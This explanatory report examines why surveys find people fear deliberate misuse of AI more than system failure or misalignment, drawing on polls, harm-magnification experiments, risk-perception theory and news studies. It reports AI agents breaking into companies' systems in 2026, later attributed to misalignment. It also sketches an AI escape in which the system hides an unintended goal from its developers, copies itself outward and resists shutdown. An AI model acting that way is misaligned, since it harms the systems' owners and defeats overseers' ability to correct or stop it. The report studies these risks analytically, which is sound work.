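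It is unclear how well the sample represents the field. The team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and 7,595 started the survey, a reported response rate of 7.6%. Only 5,318 finished, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Nobody can check whether the people who answered have the same worries about AI as those who didn't, so the low response rate may have biased the results. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey provides little information about views at the companies that build the most advanced systems.

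The survey's age is the larger problem. It was taken in mid-2024, when AI agents were far less capable than those that broke into companies' systems two years later. The results hint at how opinion might have changed since. Half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. If more researchers now agree, and they answer as the earlier group did, the share naming those worries would still be only about 5%.

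Events may have changed both groups' answers, however. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatures don't show what share of the profession agrees, or whether the signatories fear misuse even more. But a repeat of the University College London survey might well find that more than 3% rank existential risk first.

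O'Donovan and colleagues also gave the researchers a list of possible harms and compared their choices with those of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. All three usually involve a deliberate act, although a company that uses people's data without consent may not mean to hurt anyone.

Researchers are much more optimistic about AI overall than the public. Only 9% of them thought its risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. An earlier American comparison, summarised in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), found that voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, but voters considered society-wide risks from AI more likely and more damaging. Experts can therefore agree with the public about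 which danger is greater and still think that both are smaller than the public does.

### Elected officials

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, towns and cities in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, asking the same questions before and after the release of ChatGPT. Asked about the years 2025 to 2050, 83% of officials across both surveys expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, and 64% expected data to become less secure. 56% thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely.

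Like the Annenberg questions about privacy and jobs, these items describe outcomes without specifying their cause. Surveillance is deliberate, but a city council might consider its own cameras a public service rather than misuse. The high figures for surveillance and misinformation are consistent with a fear of misuse, and nothing in the main results contradicts that reading, but they can't establish that local officials rank misuse above system failure.

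The officials' views on policy suggest concern about both misuse and system failure. Among them, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules, and 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, which would mostly address system failure. Over the year between the two surveys, support for government regulation of AI in general rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The increase in negative expectations reflects worry about AI generally, and the officials' views may have changed now that AI agents are in wide use.

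British MPs have answered different questions. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% of MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. YouGov polled 108 MPs for Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy, according to UK Tech News (2023). Just 7% of Conservative MPs and 6% of Labour MPs had confidence in regulators' ability to handle AI.

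Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reports on a YouGov survey for the same network in which 67% of MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. They may have been worried about deliberate fakes, unreliable text or the quantity of such content. The MPs' trust in AI also varied greatly depending on its use, so a single question about which danger they fear more might hide as much disagreement among politicians as it does among security specialists.

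## Why intended harm looks larger than accidental harm

People in these surveys may rank misuse above system failure partly because they judge the same damage to be larger when somebody meant to cause it, an effect psychologists call harm magnification. It is unclear whether the effect applies to AI, since the main experiments are about a company boss and a dried-up river. An attempt to repeat a later result from the same researchers also appears to have failed.

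### From intent to inflated damage

According to this explanation, a person notices that a harm was deliberate and wants to blame whoever did it. They then overestimate the damage, because greater damage would justify more blame. They may do this without realizing it.

The best-supported part of this explanation is that people blame intentional harm more than accidental harm. In an experiment reported in *When empathy leads to aggression*, participants rated how severely a perpetrator should be punished. Their ratings averaged 54.5 when the perpetrator hurt someone intentionally and 21.4 when the perpetrator did so accidentally. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* reports that people across cultures blame intentional violations more, even when unintentional ones have severe consequences.

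People who want to blame someone have a reason to see more damage, because worse damage seems to justify more blame. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of research on moral judgement, describes an experiment about Jenny, who is welding in a sculpture class and either burns her partner or does not. Whether participants called her action wrong depended on what she believed and wanted, and hardly at all on the burn, but how much they blamed her depended on the burn as well. *Which Matters More* notes that observers generally judge people more harshly as the victim's injuries get worse, which fits the idea that punishment should be proportionate to harm. A prosecutor who wants a long sentence will dwell on the victim's injuries to persuade the court, and in harm magnification people would be persuading themselves in the same way.

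### The boss and the river

The best-known evidence comes from Ames and Fiske (2013), *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*. In one study, participants read about a chief executive whose poor investment cost his employees part of their pay. Half were told that he had made an honest mistake, and the rest that he had lost the money on purpose because he thought the employees would then work harder.

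Association for Psychological Science's *Budgets and Biases* says that employees in both the deliberate and accidental versions worried about debts, postponed family holidays and had lower credit ratings. They didn't know about the bad investment or the motive behind it, so they couldn't have felt the added pain of learning that their boss had hurt them deliberately. Participants still thought the employees had suffered more in the deliberate version. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports that the 80 participants rated the harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and that their ratings were 39% higher when the executive had acted on purpose.

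A rating like that is partly a matter of opinion, so Ames and Fiske also tried a task with a correct answer. They told 55 people about farmers whose river had dried up. In one version there had been too little rain, and in the other a landowner had diverted the water to damage the farmers' crops. Participants then saw seven costs in quick succession, such as $80 for medical supplies, and estimated the total, which was $2,862. Estimates averaged $2,753 among people who had read about the lack of rain, about 4% too low, and $5,120 among those who had read about the landowner, 79% too high.

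Ames and Fiske tested whether some participants had knowingly inflated the figure to punish the landowner. They paid people to be accurate and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, gave them separate spaces for the sum of the costs and for punitive damages, so that they could punish the landowner without changing the sum. People still overestimated the costs.

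People overestimated the deliberate harm but didn't underestimate the natural one, according to Thinking Slowly's *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post about the research. If the same happens with AI, the public estimates the damage from system failures roughly correctly but overestimates the damage from misuse.

### Does the wish to blame cause the error?

In the studies where the same person did harm either on purpose or by accident, Ames and Fiske also measured how much participants wanted to blame, condemn and punish him. They report that this motivation "fully mediated" the effect, meaning that once they accounted for it, intent had no detectable further effect on how much harm participants saw. They couldn't run this analysis on the river study because nobody was responsible for the lack of rain.

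The mediation result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers varied the intent in the stories but measured the wish to blame without varying it. People also blame more when the damage is greater, so participants might have overestimated the harm for some other reason and then wanted to blame the man more, which could produce much the same pattern in the data.

In *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske (2015) looked for more direct evidence of the motive to blame. Earlier work had mostly inferred it from ratings of blameworthiness, but a person can call someone blameworthy without being keen to do anything about it. Ames and Fiske borrowed methods from animal research, where scientists judge how much an animal wants something by whether it chooses it over alternatives and how hard it works to get it. After reading about intentional harm,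 participants were more likely to choose blaming, condemning and punishing over other appealing tasks. A second experiment measured effort, speed and persistence. These experiments support the idea that deliberate harm makes people want to blame, but people could have a strong wish to blame without misjudging the damage.

### A failed replication

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 online experiments from one leading journal, including one finding from the 2015 paper. They tested that finding with 723 participants, compared with 201 in the original. Before the replications, 162 social scientists traded in a market on which findings would hold up. Based on their trades, this finding was among the 12 rated most likely to replicate, and ten of those 12 did.

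This study was almost certainly one of the two that didn't replicate. Holzmeister and colleagues tested the difference between the original effect and the new one and found a P value of 0.034, so a gap that large would be unlikely if the true effect were the same in both. Assuming two groups of equal size, that P value and the sample sizes imply an original effect of about 0.36 standard deviations and a new one of about 0.02, which is practically zero. The replication was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds the size of the original.

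The failed replication doesn't rule out harm magnification. Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one result per paper and warn that the outcome doesn't necessarily apply to a paper's other results. The river and investment studies appeared in a different journal and weren't part of the replication project. But both studies were small. The river study had fewer than 30 people per version if the groups were equal. Small studies that find a large effect often overestimate it.

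Other teams have found similar effects with different materials. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* reports an experiment with about 330 participants in which perceived harm averaged 4.49 when the person had bad intentions, 2.99 when the text gave no particular intention and 2.32 when the intentions were good. This is weaker support than it looks, because contempt may be part of what makes appropriation harmful, in which case participants weren't mistaken to see more harm when the intentions were bad.

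Scientific American describes another experiment, in which researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania told participants about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state whose nurse cuts off her food supply. Participants who thought the nurse did this on purpose credited Ann with more mental faculties than those who thought it was an accident. Deliberate harm may therefore seem larger partly because the victim seems more capable of suffering.

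A related finding has held up better. People judge an action that harms someone directly to be less moral than one that does the same harm as a by-product. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* reports replications with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans, though the effect was weaker than in the original study. But this finding is about how moral an act seems, and the evidence that intent affects moral judgements is much stronger than the evidence that it makes people misjudge the amount of damage.

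### What a ratio of 1.86 would mean

Dividing $5,120 by $2,753 gives about 1.86. If that ratio carried over to AI, a system failure would have to cost $18.6 million to look as bad as a misuse case, such as fraud, that cost $10 million.

The 1.86 ratio is a poor conversion rate because it comes from one vignette, which compares a malicious landowner with the weather. Scientific American describes the non-malicious version as an accidental diversion by a man, but both Association for Psychological Science accounts describe a lack of rain. An AI system failure is not much like a lack of rain, since people can blame the company that built the system for carelessness. The investment study is a closer match because it compares malice with an honest mistake. Its ratio was 1.39, although that comes from a rating scale rather than dollar amounts.

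The true ratio for the river may be smaller too. The effects in Holzmeister and colleagues' replications averaged 45% of the originals. If the river effect shrank in the same proportion, the gap between the two versions would fall from $2,367 to about $1,065, and the ratio would also be about 1.39. This is a rough guess because the average comes from other experiments.

Even if people overestimated the damage from misuse by a factor of 1.86 and judged everything else correctly, they would rank the two risks wrongly only if the expected harm from system failure were between 1 and 1.86 times that from misuse. If system failure were three times as bad, they would still rank system failure first. If misuse were worse, they would be right to rank it first but would overestimate the difference.

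The ratio also measures only judged damage, not judged probability, which people disagree about far more. For example, the middle half of the national security practitioners' estimates for loss of control spanned a fivefold range. Dread and news coverage can also affect how people judge the risks. Harm magnification may contribute to misuse's lead in the polls, but it is unlikely to be the main factor in whether the public ranks the two risks correctly.

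### When the protector does the harm

Betrayal aversion, people's particular resentment of harm from something that was supposed to protect them, can work in the opposite direction. Koehler and Gershoff (2003), who named the effect, found that people reacted more angrily and wanted harsher punishment when a bad act broke a duty to protect than when the same act didn't.

Their air bag example shows how much extra risk people will accept to avoid a betrayal. With one air bag, drivers had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. The other cut this to 1% but added a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill the driver. The second was safer, with a total risk of 1.01%, yet most people chose the first, accepting almost twice the risk of death. When the extra 0.01% risk was unrelated to the air bag's protective role, most people chose the safer air bag.

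Some AI systems have a similar role. A hospital might use one to spot tumours, a carmaker to brake before a collision, or an army to warn of missiles. If such a system causes the disaster it was supposed to prevent, betrayal aversion should make people resent it more than an equally harmful failure in a system that wasn't meant to protect them. This effect may even outweigh harm magnification, so that a missed tumour angers people more than a criminal's fake invoice. That would fit the nuclear specialists' fear of a false warning, although they have a simpler reason to fear one, since it could start a nuclear war.

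But betrayal aversion doesn't always make system failure seem worse than misuse. An official who uses a police AI system to persecute opponents has also deliberately betrayed people he had a duty to protect. And many AI products come with no promise of protection, so a chatbot that invents a quotation may annoy its user without betraying them. The effect is most likely to matter for a fairly narrow group of systems, which questions about AI and humanity in general probably don't bring to mind.

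### Seeing intent in the machine

Harm magnification depends on whether people think a harm was intended, and they may think so even when a machine caused it. Some respondents to the Quinnipiac poll presumably pictured autonomous agents that want to hurt us. For them, both options described deliberate harm, so harm magnification would have made both seem larger. It could explain a greater fear of misuse among these respondents only if human intent seems more real or more blameworthy to them than a machine's.

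*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, largely because they saw less prejudice behind it. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo et al., 2021) compared reactions to the same acts by people and by machines, and concluded more broadly that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. That would make people less likely to magnify the harm when a machine is at fault.

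The difference can change, however. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blamed an AI system more for a moral transgression when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. All three studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which write out their reasoning and keep working on a task for hours. As systems behave more like people, the public may judge their failures more like crimes, which would tend to narrow the gap between fear of misuse and fear of system failure.

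Anthropic's break-ins would make a good test of whether harm magnification extends to AI, because the company changed its explanation from operational failure to misalignment while the damage stayed the same. If it does extend to AI, people who read the later explanation should estimate more damage than people who read the earlier one.

### When it makes sense to weigh intent

Ames and Fiske argue that harm magnification can lead governments to spend too much on preventing murders and terrorist attacks when some of the money would do more good against problems such as malnutrition and global warming. The same argument would apply to a government that spent heavily on stopping AI fraud and neglected unreliable medical software.

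But people have good reason to worry more about deliberate harm, because intent is evidence about the future. Someone who hurt others on purpose may well do it again. Tsoi (2019) notes that thinking about what other people believe helps us predict their behaviour and identify potential enemies. People also judge character by motives, apart from the act. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, cite a study about a chief executive who asks for a marble table engraved with his own likeness. Participants judged his character worse than that of one who asked for a cash bonus, though they considered neither request wrong. Even Ames and Fiske (2015) link the perception of intent to "social prediction and control".

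Suppose a software fault and a gang of fraudsters each cost a bank's customers $1 million this year. Engineers repair the fault, leaving a 10% chance that it will cost another $1 million next year. The gang is still free and has a 70% chance of stealing the same amount again. Over the two years, the expected loss is $1.1 million from the fault and $1.7 million from the gang, so a customer can reasonably worry roughly 1.5 times as much about the gang as about the fault. The reason to worry more about the gang is stronger if it adapts to the bank's new defences.

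This defence works less well for AI than for most technology. A fault in a widely used model exists in every copy, so it can do the same harm thousands of times before anyone notices. Anthropic's break-ins suggest that a misaligned system can be as persistent as a criminal, and a more capable one might also evade attempts to stop it. The likelihood of repetition is therefore a decent reason to fear misuse more than a one-off mistake. It is a weaker reason to fear misuse more than misalignment, and the Quinnipiac question was mostly about something like misalignment.

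The defence also does not excuse the people who got the sum wrong. They were adding up costs the farmers had already paid, so whether the landowner would divert the river again made no difference to the total. Someone who makes this mistake and also allows for repetition counts intent twice. If the bank's customer multiplies the gang's thefts by 1.86, the expected loss rises from $1.7 million to about $3.2 million. The gang then looks almost three times as costly as the fault, when the evidence supports about one and a half times.

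## How dread, familiarity and news coverage affect the ranking

Besides intent, psychologists have studied how dread and familiarity affect how dangerous something seems. Their best-known theory seems to predict the wrong order for AI. It implies that people should fear an AI system that escapes human control more than a scam phone call, because the escape sounds more dreadful and less familiar, but surveys that compare the two generally find the opposite.

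### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales. These included whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. This became known as the psychometric approach because it measures people's impressions of a hazard instead of counting deaths.

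The scales overlap a good deal, so a hazard that seems catastrophic usually seems uncontrollable too. Researchers therefore use factor analysis, a statistical method which groups scales that rise and fall together. It usually reduces the nine scales to two factors, and Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) is the standard reference for both. The first factor, dread, combines lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect or poorly understood.

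In the early studies, people rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people considered them more familiar and much less catastrophic. Across the 30 hazards, people judged something riskier the more they dreaded it and the more likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal.

Risk ratings don't always divide into these two factors. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found that catastrophe, dread and fatal consequences consistently grouped together, but that lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for half of the hazards. Lack of control distinguishes an escaped AI system from most other dangers. If control is partly separate from dread, people may agree that an AI system is uncontrollable without finding it especially dreadful.

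### Four AI hazards on the two scales

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how much people dread AI hazards and how familiar they find them. In the study, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, rated seven digital hazards on seven-point scales. Phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into clicking malicious links, averaged 4.25 for dread and 2.69 for unfamiliarity. Online identity theft averaged 4.60 and 3.36. Generative AI, defined in the questionnaire as systems such as ChatGPT that create text, images or video, averaged 4.39 and 4.50, making it the least familiar of the seven.

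None of those items is exactly one of the four hazards below, so each placement involves some guesswork.

| Hazard | Dread | Unfamiliarity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a cloned voice | Moderate | Low | Measured for phishing and identity theft, reasoned for voice cloning |
| Bioweapon made with AI help | Very high | Fairly high | Reasoned |
| Medical error by an AI system | Moderate | Moderate | Reasoned, with some measurements of how threatening medical AI seems |
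| AI that escapes human control | Very high | Very high | Reasoned, with generative AI in general measured as unfamiliar |

Voice cloning is a new version of an old trick, so it probably belongs near phishing. A bioweapon could kill large numbers of people who never accepted the risk, but epidemics and terrorism are familiar, even if AI's part in making a weapon is not. An escaped AI system would be new, uncontrollable and possibly catastrophic.

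The medical error is the hardest to rank. It can be fatal, and the patient may have had no say in the use of AI, but it usually harms one person at a time. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) surveyed 891 people in Germany, who found AI in medicine less threatening than AI that screens job or loan applicants. They weren't very worried about a system that recognises an illness or recommends a therapy, but were more apprehensive about one that chooses the treatment on its own. An error is therefore likely to inspire less dread if a doctor could have caught it.

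### What the theory gets wrong

In the Clearer Thinking ratings, scams ranked far above superintelligence, even though on this map the escaped system should worry people more than the scam. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in general, describing it as high in novelty and low in perceived control, both of which usually go with higher perceived risk.

The contradiction is less stark for some polls because misuse includes bioweapons, which rank nearly as high on both scales as an escaped AI system. Quinnipiac asked about harm to humanity, so some respondents may have been comparing two dreaded catastrophes, and the theory doesn't clearly predict which one people would fear more.

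Carbone and colleagues' overall risk ratings are a more direct problem for the theory. Their participants dreaded generative AI slightly more than phishing and found it far less familiar, but rated its risk at 3.94 and that of phishing at 6.14. This may be partly because phishing is a crime, while generative AI has many harmless uses. Internet browsing, also mostly harmless, had the lowest risk rating, 3.38. So the ratings don't show that people would rate an escaped AI system below phishing.

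Unfamiliarity appears to add little to perceived risk. For each of the seven hazards, people who dreaded it more also rated it riskier, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.47. The correlations between unfamiliarity and perceived risk ranged from -0.17 to 0.12. If the same is true of AI catastrophes, the novelty of an escaped AI system adds almost nothing to how risky people think it is, but they would probably still dread it more than an AI scam.

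A better explanation may be that the early studies asked about things respondents already knew existed, such as nuclear power and X-rays, even if they disagreed about how dangerous those things were. No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so someone can find the idea terrifying and still doubt that it will ever happen. Three possible additions to the theory would each explain that doubt.

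### Scams are easier to remember

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call availability. Most people can probably recall a deepfake, or a friend who got a suspicious call, but they have seen an AI takeover only in films.

If availability explains the ranking, people should rate misuse above system failure mainly on likelihood. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements, and the table shows average ratings on a scale from -100 to +100.

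| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood, public | Personal risk, public | Likelihood, experts | Personal risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | 90.5 | 77.8 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | 57.2 | -24.2 | 43.9 |
| destroys humanity | -19.8 | 42.3 | -76.0 | 30.7 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 20.9 | 79.0 | 4.9 |

The public and the experts both gave criminal misuse the highest risk rating of all 71 statements. The public rated it only 11 points above loss of control on risk, but almost 50 points above it on likelihood. The expert ratings follow the same pattern with larger gaps, though they are less precise because only about 25 experts rated each statement.

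Likelihood can't be the whole explanation, because across all 71 statements it barely correlated with perceived risk (0.15 among the public). People thought AI was quite likely to diagnose illnesses but didn't find that very risky. Likelihood presumably matters more when an outcome is clearly bad, as criminal misuse and loss of control both are.

The public gave human extinction a lower personal risk rating than criminal misuse, even though extinction would kill the respondents too. They may have thought extinction unlikely, but they also rated it less negative when another question told them to assume that each development had come true. The destruction of humanity scored -43.4 and criminal misuse -66.1, which taken literally means that the public would rather have everyone die than have criminals misuse AI.

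That result shouldn't be taken literally, since Brauner and colleagues say their method captures quick emotional reactions more than careful weighing. Some people probably couldn't take the extinction statement seriously even when told to assume it was true. This weakens the survey as evidence about severity, but also suggests why the escaped system doesn't rank first despite the dread it inspires. If people rate a very bad outcome and an unimaginably bad one almost the same, the more believable danger tends to rank higher.

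Judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind, known as availability, can be reasonable. Criminals do use AI, and a person who remembers several scams has some evidence of how common they are. Memory misleads only if some harms are easier to notice than others. A fraud victim usually finds out when the money is gone, but a patient may never learn that an AI system missed a tumour on a scan. People relying on memory would then underestimate medical errors compared with fraud, even if both were equally common.

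Availability also predicts that people will think of everyday AI mistakes, which fits the answers in the Civiqs poll. Availability fits the Quinnipiac poll less well, because misuse still ranked higher when the break-ins by AI agents were fresh in people's memory.

### AI as a tool without goals

Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may not fear its escape, because the idea seems confused to them. A hammer can break, and a burglar can use it to smash a window, but it can't decide to do anything. On this view, AI can cause accidents and people can misuse it, but misalignment makes little sense.

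*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI. Of these, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals or drives, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Respondents who held one of these beliefs tended to hold the other, and to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that may be hard to control, and 51% of all respondents expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

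The experts' answers varied with how much they knew about safety research. One question asked how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", which means methods of checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought a misbehaving AI could always be turned off, compared with 41% of the others.

This difference is weaker evidence than it seems. About 23% of respondents knew the term that well, or between 20 and 26 people, since not everyone finished the survey, so the 15% is only three or four people. Some of those who knew the term must also have been professional safety researchers, almost all of whom rejected the claim about turning AI off. If every safety researcher in the survey was in the informed group and none of them agreed with the claim, about a quarter of the other informed experts would have agreed.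 That is still lower than 41%, but with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about how to control it. The survey measured familiarity and scepticism at the same time, so it can't show which came first, and only about 10% of those invited took part. Field also had participants read a short text about AI, which for some warned of its dangers, and their opinions hardly changed. This is weak evidence that a little information would not change the ranking.

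The view of AI as a tool may explain some experts' ranking, but it fits the public less well. The German public leaned towards thinking humans will lose control of AI within ten years, while experts in the same survey leaned against it. Many Americans in the Quinnipiac poll saw AI as a possible threat to human survival but still worried more about people misusing it.

The tool view also can't explain why misuse would rank above accidents, since tools break. At most it explains a low ranking for misalignment.

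### A story with too many steps

A third explanation is that people would have to accept too many unfamiliar events to believe a story about an escaped AI. In a voice-clone scam, a criminal copies a voice and the victim sends money. To escape and cause a disaster, an AI system might have to acquire a goal nobody intended, hide that goal from its developers, copy itself to an outside computer, find money or equipment, and resist attempts to shut it down.

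More steps should make a story less likely. If each step had an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the two-step scam would happen 64% of the time and the six-step disaster about 26%. The 80% figure is invented, but the scam would be more likely at any probability below 100%, as long as it is the same for each step.

But people are bad at this sort of arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that adding a plausible detail can make a story seem more likely, even though each added detail can only make the story less likely. Long stories can also be easy to remember. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make artificial general intelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

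To carry out a biological attack, a terrorist would have to design a pathogen with AI's help, obtain materials, produce the pathogen, keep it alive and release it, which is nearly as many steps as an AI's escape would take. Yet the national security professionals put misuse such as AI-enabled biological weapons at the top of their list. The familiarity of the steps may matter more than their number, since people already know what terrorists want and what diseases do. If so, incidents like the break-ins of 2026 should gradually make escape stories more believable.

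This is the least tested of the three explanations. A researcher could test it by describing the same AI disaster as a sequence of two steps to some people and six steps to others, then asking both groups how likely it is.

### How news passes through society

Individual psychology doesn't explain where people get their examples. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed that information about a danger passes through "stations", such as scientists, government agencies, the news media, campaign groups and friends, which can strengthen or weaken it. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it and passes on a changed version. People tend to find a claim more believable when several sources repeat it.

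Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They wrote that the radiation would probably kill no one, but the accident led to stricter regulation, more opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. The same process can also make people worry less about a risk. Smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt got relatively little public concern for the harm they did.

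The risks the public hears about can be narrowed down before journalists are involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing the pesticide ethylene dibromide amid intense public concern about contaminated food and water. The agency focused on exposure through food and water, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source. The public then heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not from the air.

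Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts. Taken strictly, this would make it meaningless to ask whether the public ranks AI risks correctly. But they also warn that weak public reactions can lead to harm through "underestimation", and people can underestimate a risk only if a higher estimate would be more accurate.

For AI, the theory alone doesn't predict which risk will seem larger. A bank's warning about cloned voices or a relative's story about a scam call could strengthen fear of misuse. A company's disclosure that its model broke into someone else's systems could do the same for fear of system failure. Three Mile Island was itself a system failure, so a risk can be strongly amplified even when nobody intended harm.

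The counts of news stories that other researchers cite don't separate AI misuse from system failure, which would be the obvious test of how coverage affects the ranking. Brauner and colleagues describe an analysis by Fast and Horvitz of three decades of New York Times articles, which found more coverage after 2009 and more positive than negative reporting overall. They also describe a study of newspaper headlines by Sanguinetti and Palomo, which found that coverage increased and became more negative after the launch of ChatGPT, and that it often portrayed AI as autonomous, opaque and beyond human control.

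This is some evidence against the idea that news coverage explains why people fear misuse more. If headlines mostly show AI as out of control, they should raise fear of system failure instead. But these counts cover only headlines in large newspapers. They leave out warnings from banks, local reports of fraud and conversations with friends, which may well focus more on misuse. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) notes a lack of systematic research on how people form perceptions of AI risk. A useful study would count stories about misuse, accidents and misalignment separately, and weight each by the number of people who saw it.

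### Do extinction stories distract people?

Some critics worry that news about AI catastrophes distracts people from harm that is already happening. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, extinction stories should reduce concern about scams and deepfakes.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

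The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The critics' best evidence comes from the second experiment, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such fall in the third experiment, which was the largest.

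The experiments are fairly good evidence that a few headlines don't displace people's present concerns, but they can't show what years of coverage do. They took place between February and June 2024, before AI agents had broken into real companies during tests. They also compared immediate risks with existential ones, which isn't the same as comparing misuse with system failure. The immediate risks included misinformation, which is often deliberate, but also bias and job losses.

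Participants rated existential risks as much less likely than immediate ones, but about equal in impact if they occurred. This is the second survey in which people gave human extinction hardly any extra weight. A ten-point scale may be partly the reason, because someone who rates misinformation a nine can rate extinction only one point higher. If people see two dangers as about equally bad, they will worry more about the likelier one. This seems to be the best available explanation for why people don't rank AI system failure first, even though it is dreadful and unfamiliar.

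### When dread itself does harm

Dread can lead people to avoid one danger and die from a greater one. The best-known case followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, Gigerenzer (2004) argued that many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. He compared the last three months of 2001 with the same months in earlier years and estimated that about 350 additional people died on the roads, more than the 246 passengers and crew aboard the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the estimate to a full year, which raised it to about 1,500 deaths.

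Comparing the additional road deaths with the deaths on the planes makes the effect sound larger than it was, since the attacks killed almost 3,000 people in all. The estimate is also uncertain. Sivak and Flannagan (2004) used a different method for the same three months and got 1,018 additional deaths, nearly three times Gigerenzer's first figure. Su and colleagues (2009) found the increase in road deaths mainly in the Northeast, near the attacks in New York, and suggested that stress and impaired driving caused it, rather than a nationwide switch from planes to cars.

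Fear was one reason people flew less, but airport security also took longer and some companies cut back on travel. The fear wasn't obviously foolish in October 2001, when nobody knew whether more hijackings would follow. Dread plausibly caused some deaths on the roads, but the exact number depends heavily on what would have happened without it.

In this case the dreaded danger was a deliberate attack and the familiar one was an accident, so fear of AI misuse could in principle have a similar effect. Suppose a hospital fears that hackers will tamper with the results of an AI system that helps doctors read scans, so it switches the system off. If doctors miss 5 tumours in 100 with the system and 8 without it, the hospital will miss three more in every 100. Switching the system off would be safer only if hackers would otherwise have caused more harm than that.

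## How the ranking appears in government institutions and law

Governments have only partly repeated the hospital's mistake of overrating misuse. Repeated in full, it would leave a country with institutes that study criminals and hostile states, laws that punish them, and nobody responsible for AI systems that go wrong by themselves. Government institutes and executive actions have focused more on misuse. But the main laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) also cover systems that escape human control, and lawmakers wrote several of them before AI agents broke into companies' systems in 2026. These laws mostly leave out ordinary accidents.

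### Reasons that don't depend on public opinion

Governments might focus on misuse even if voters had no view, possibly because security agencies exist to deal with adversaries. An intelligence service that starts working on AI will therefore probably look first for people who might exploit it.

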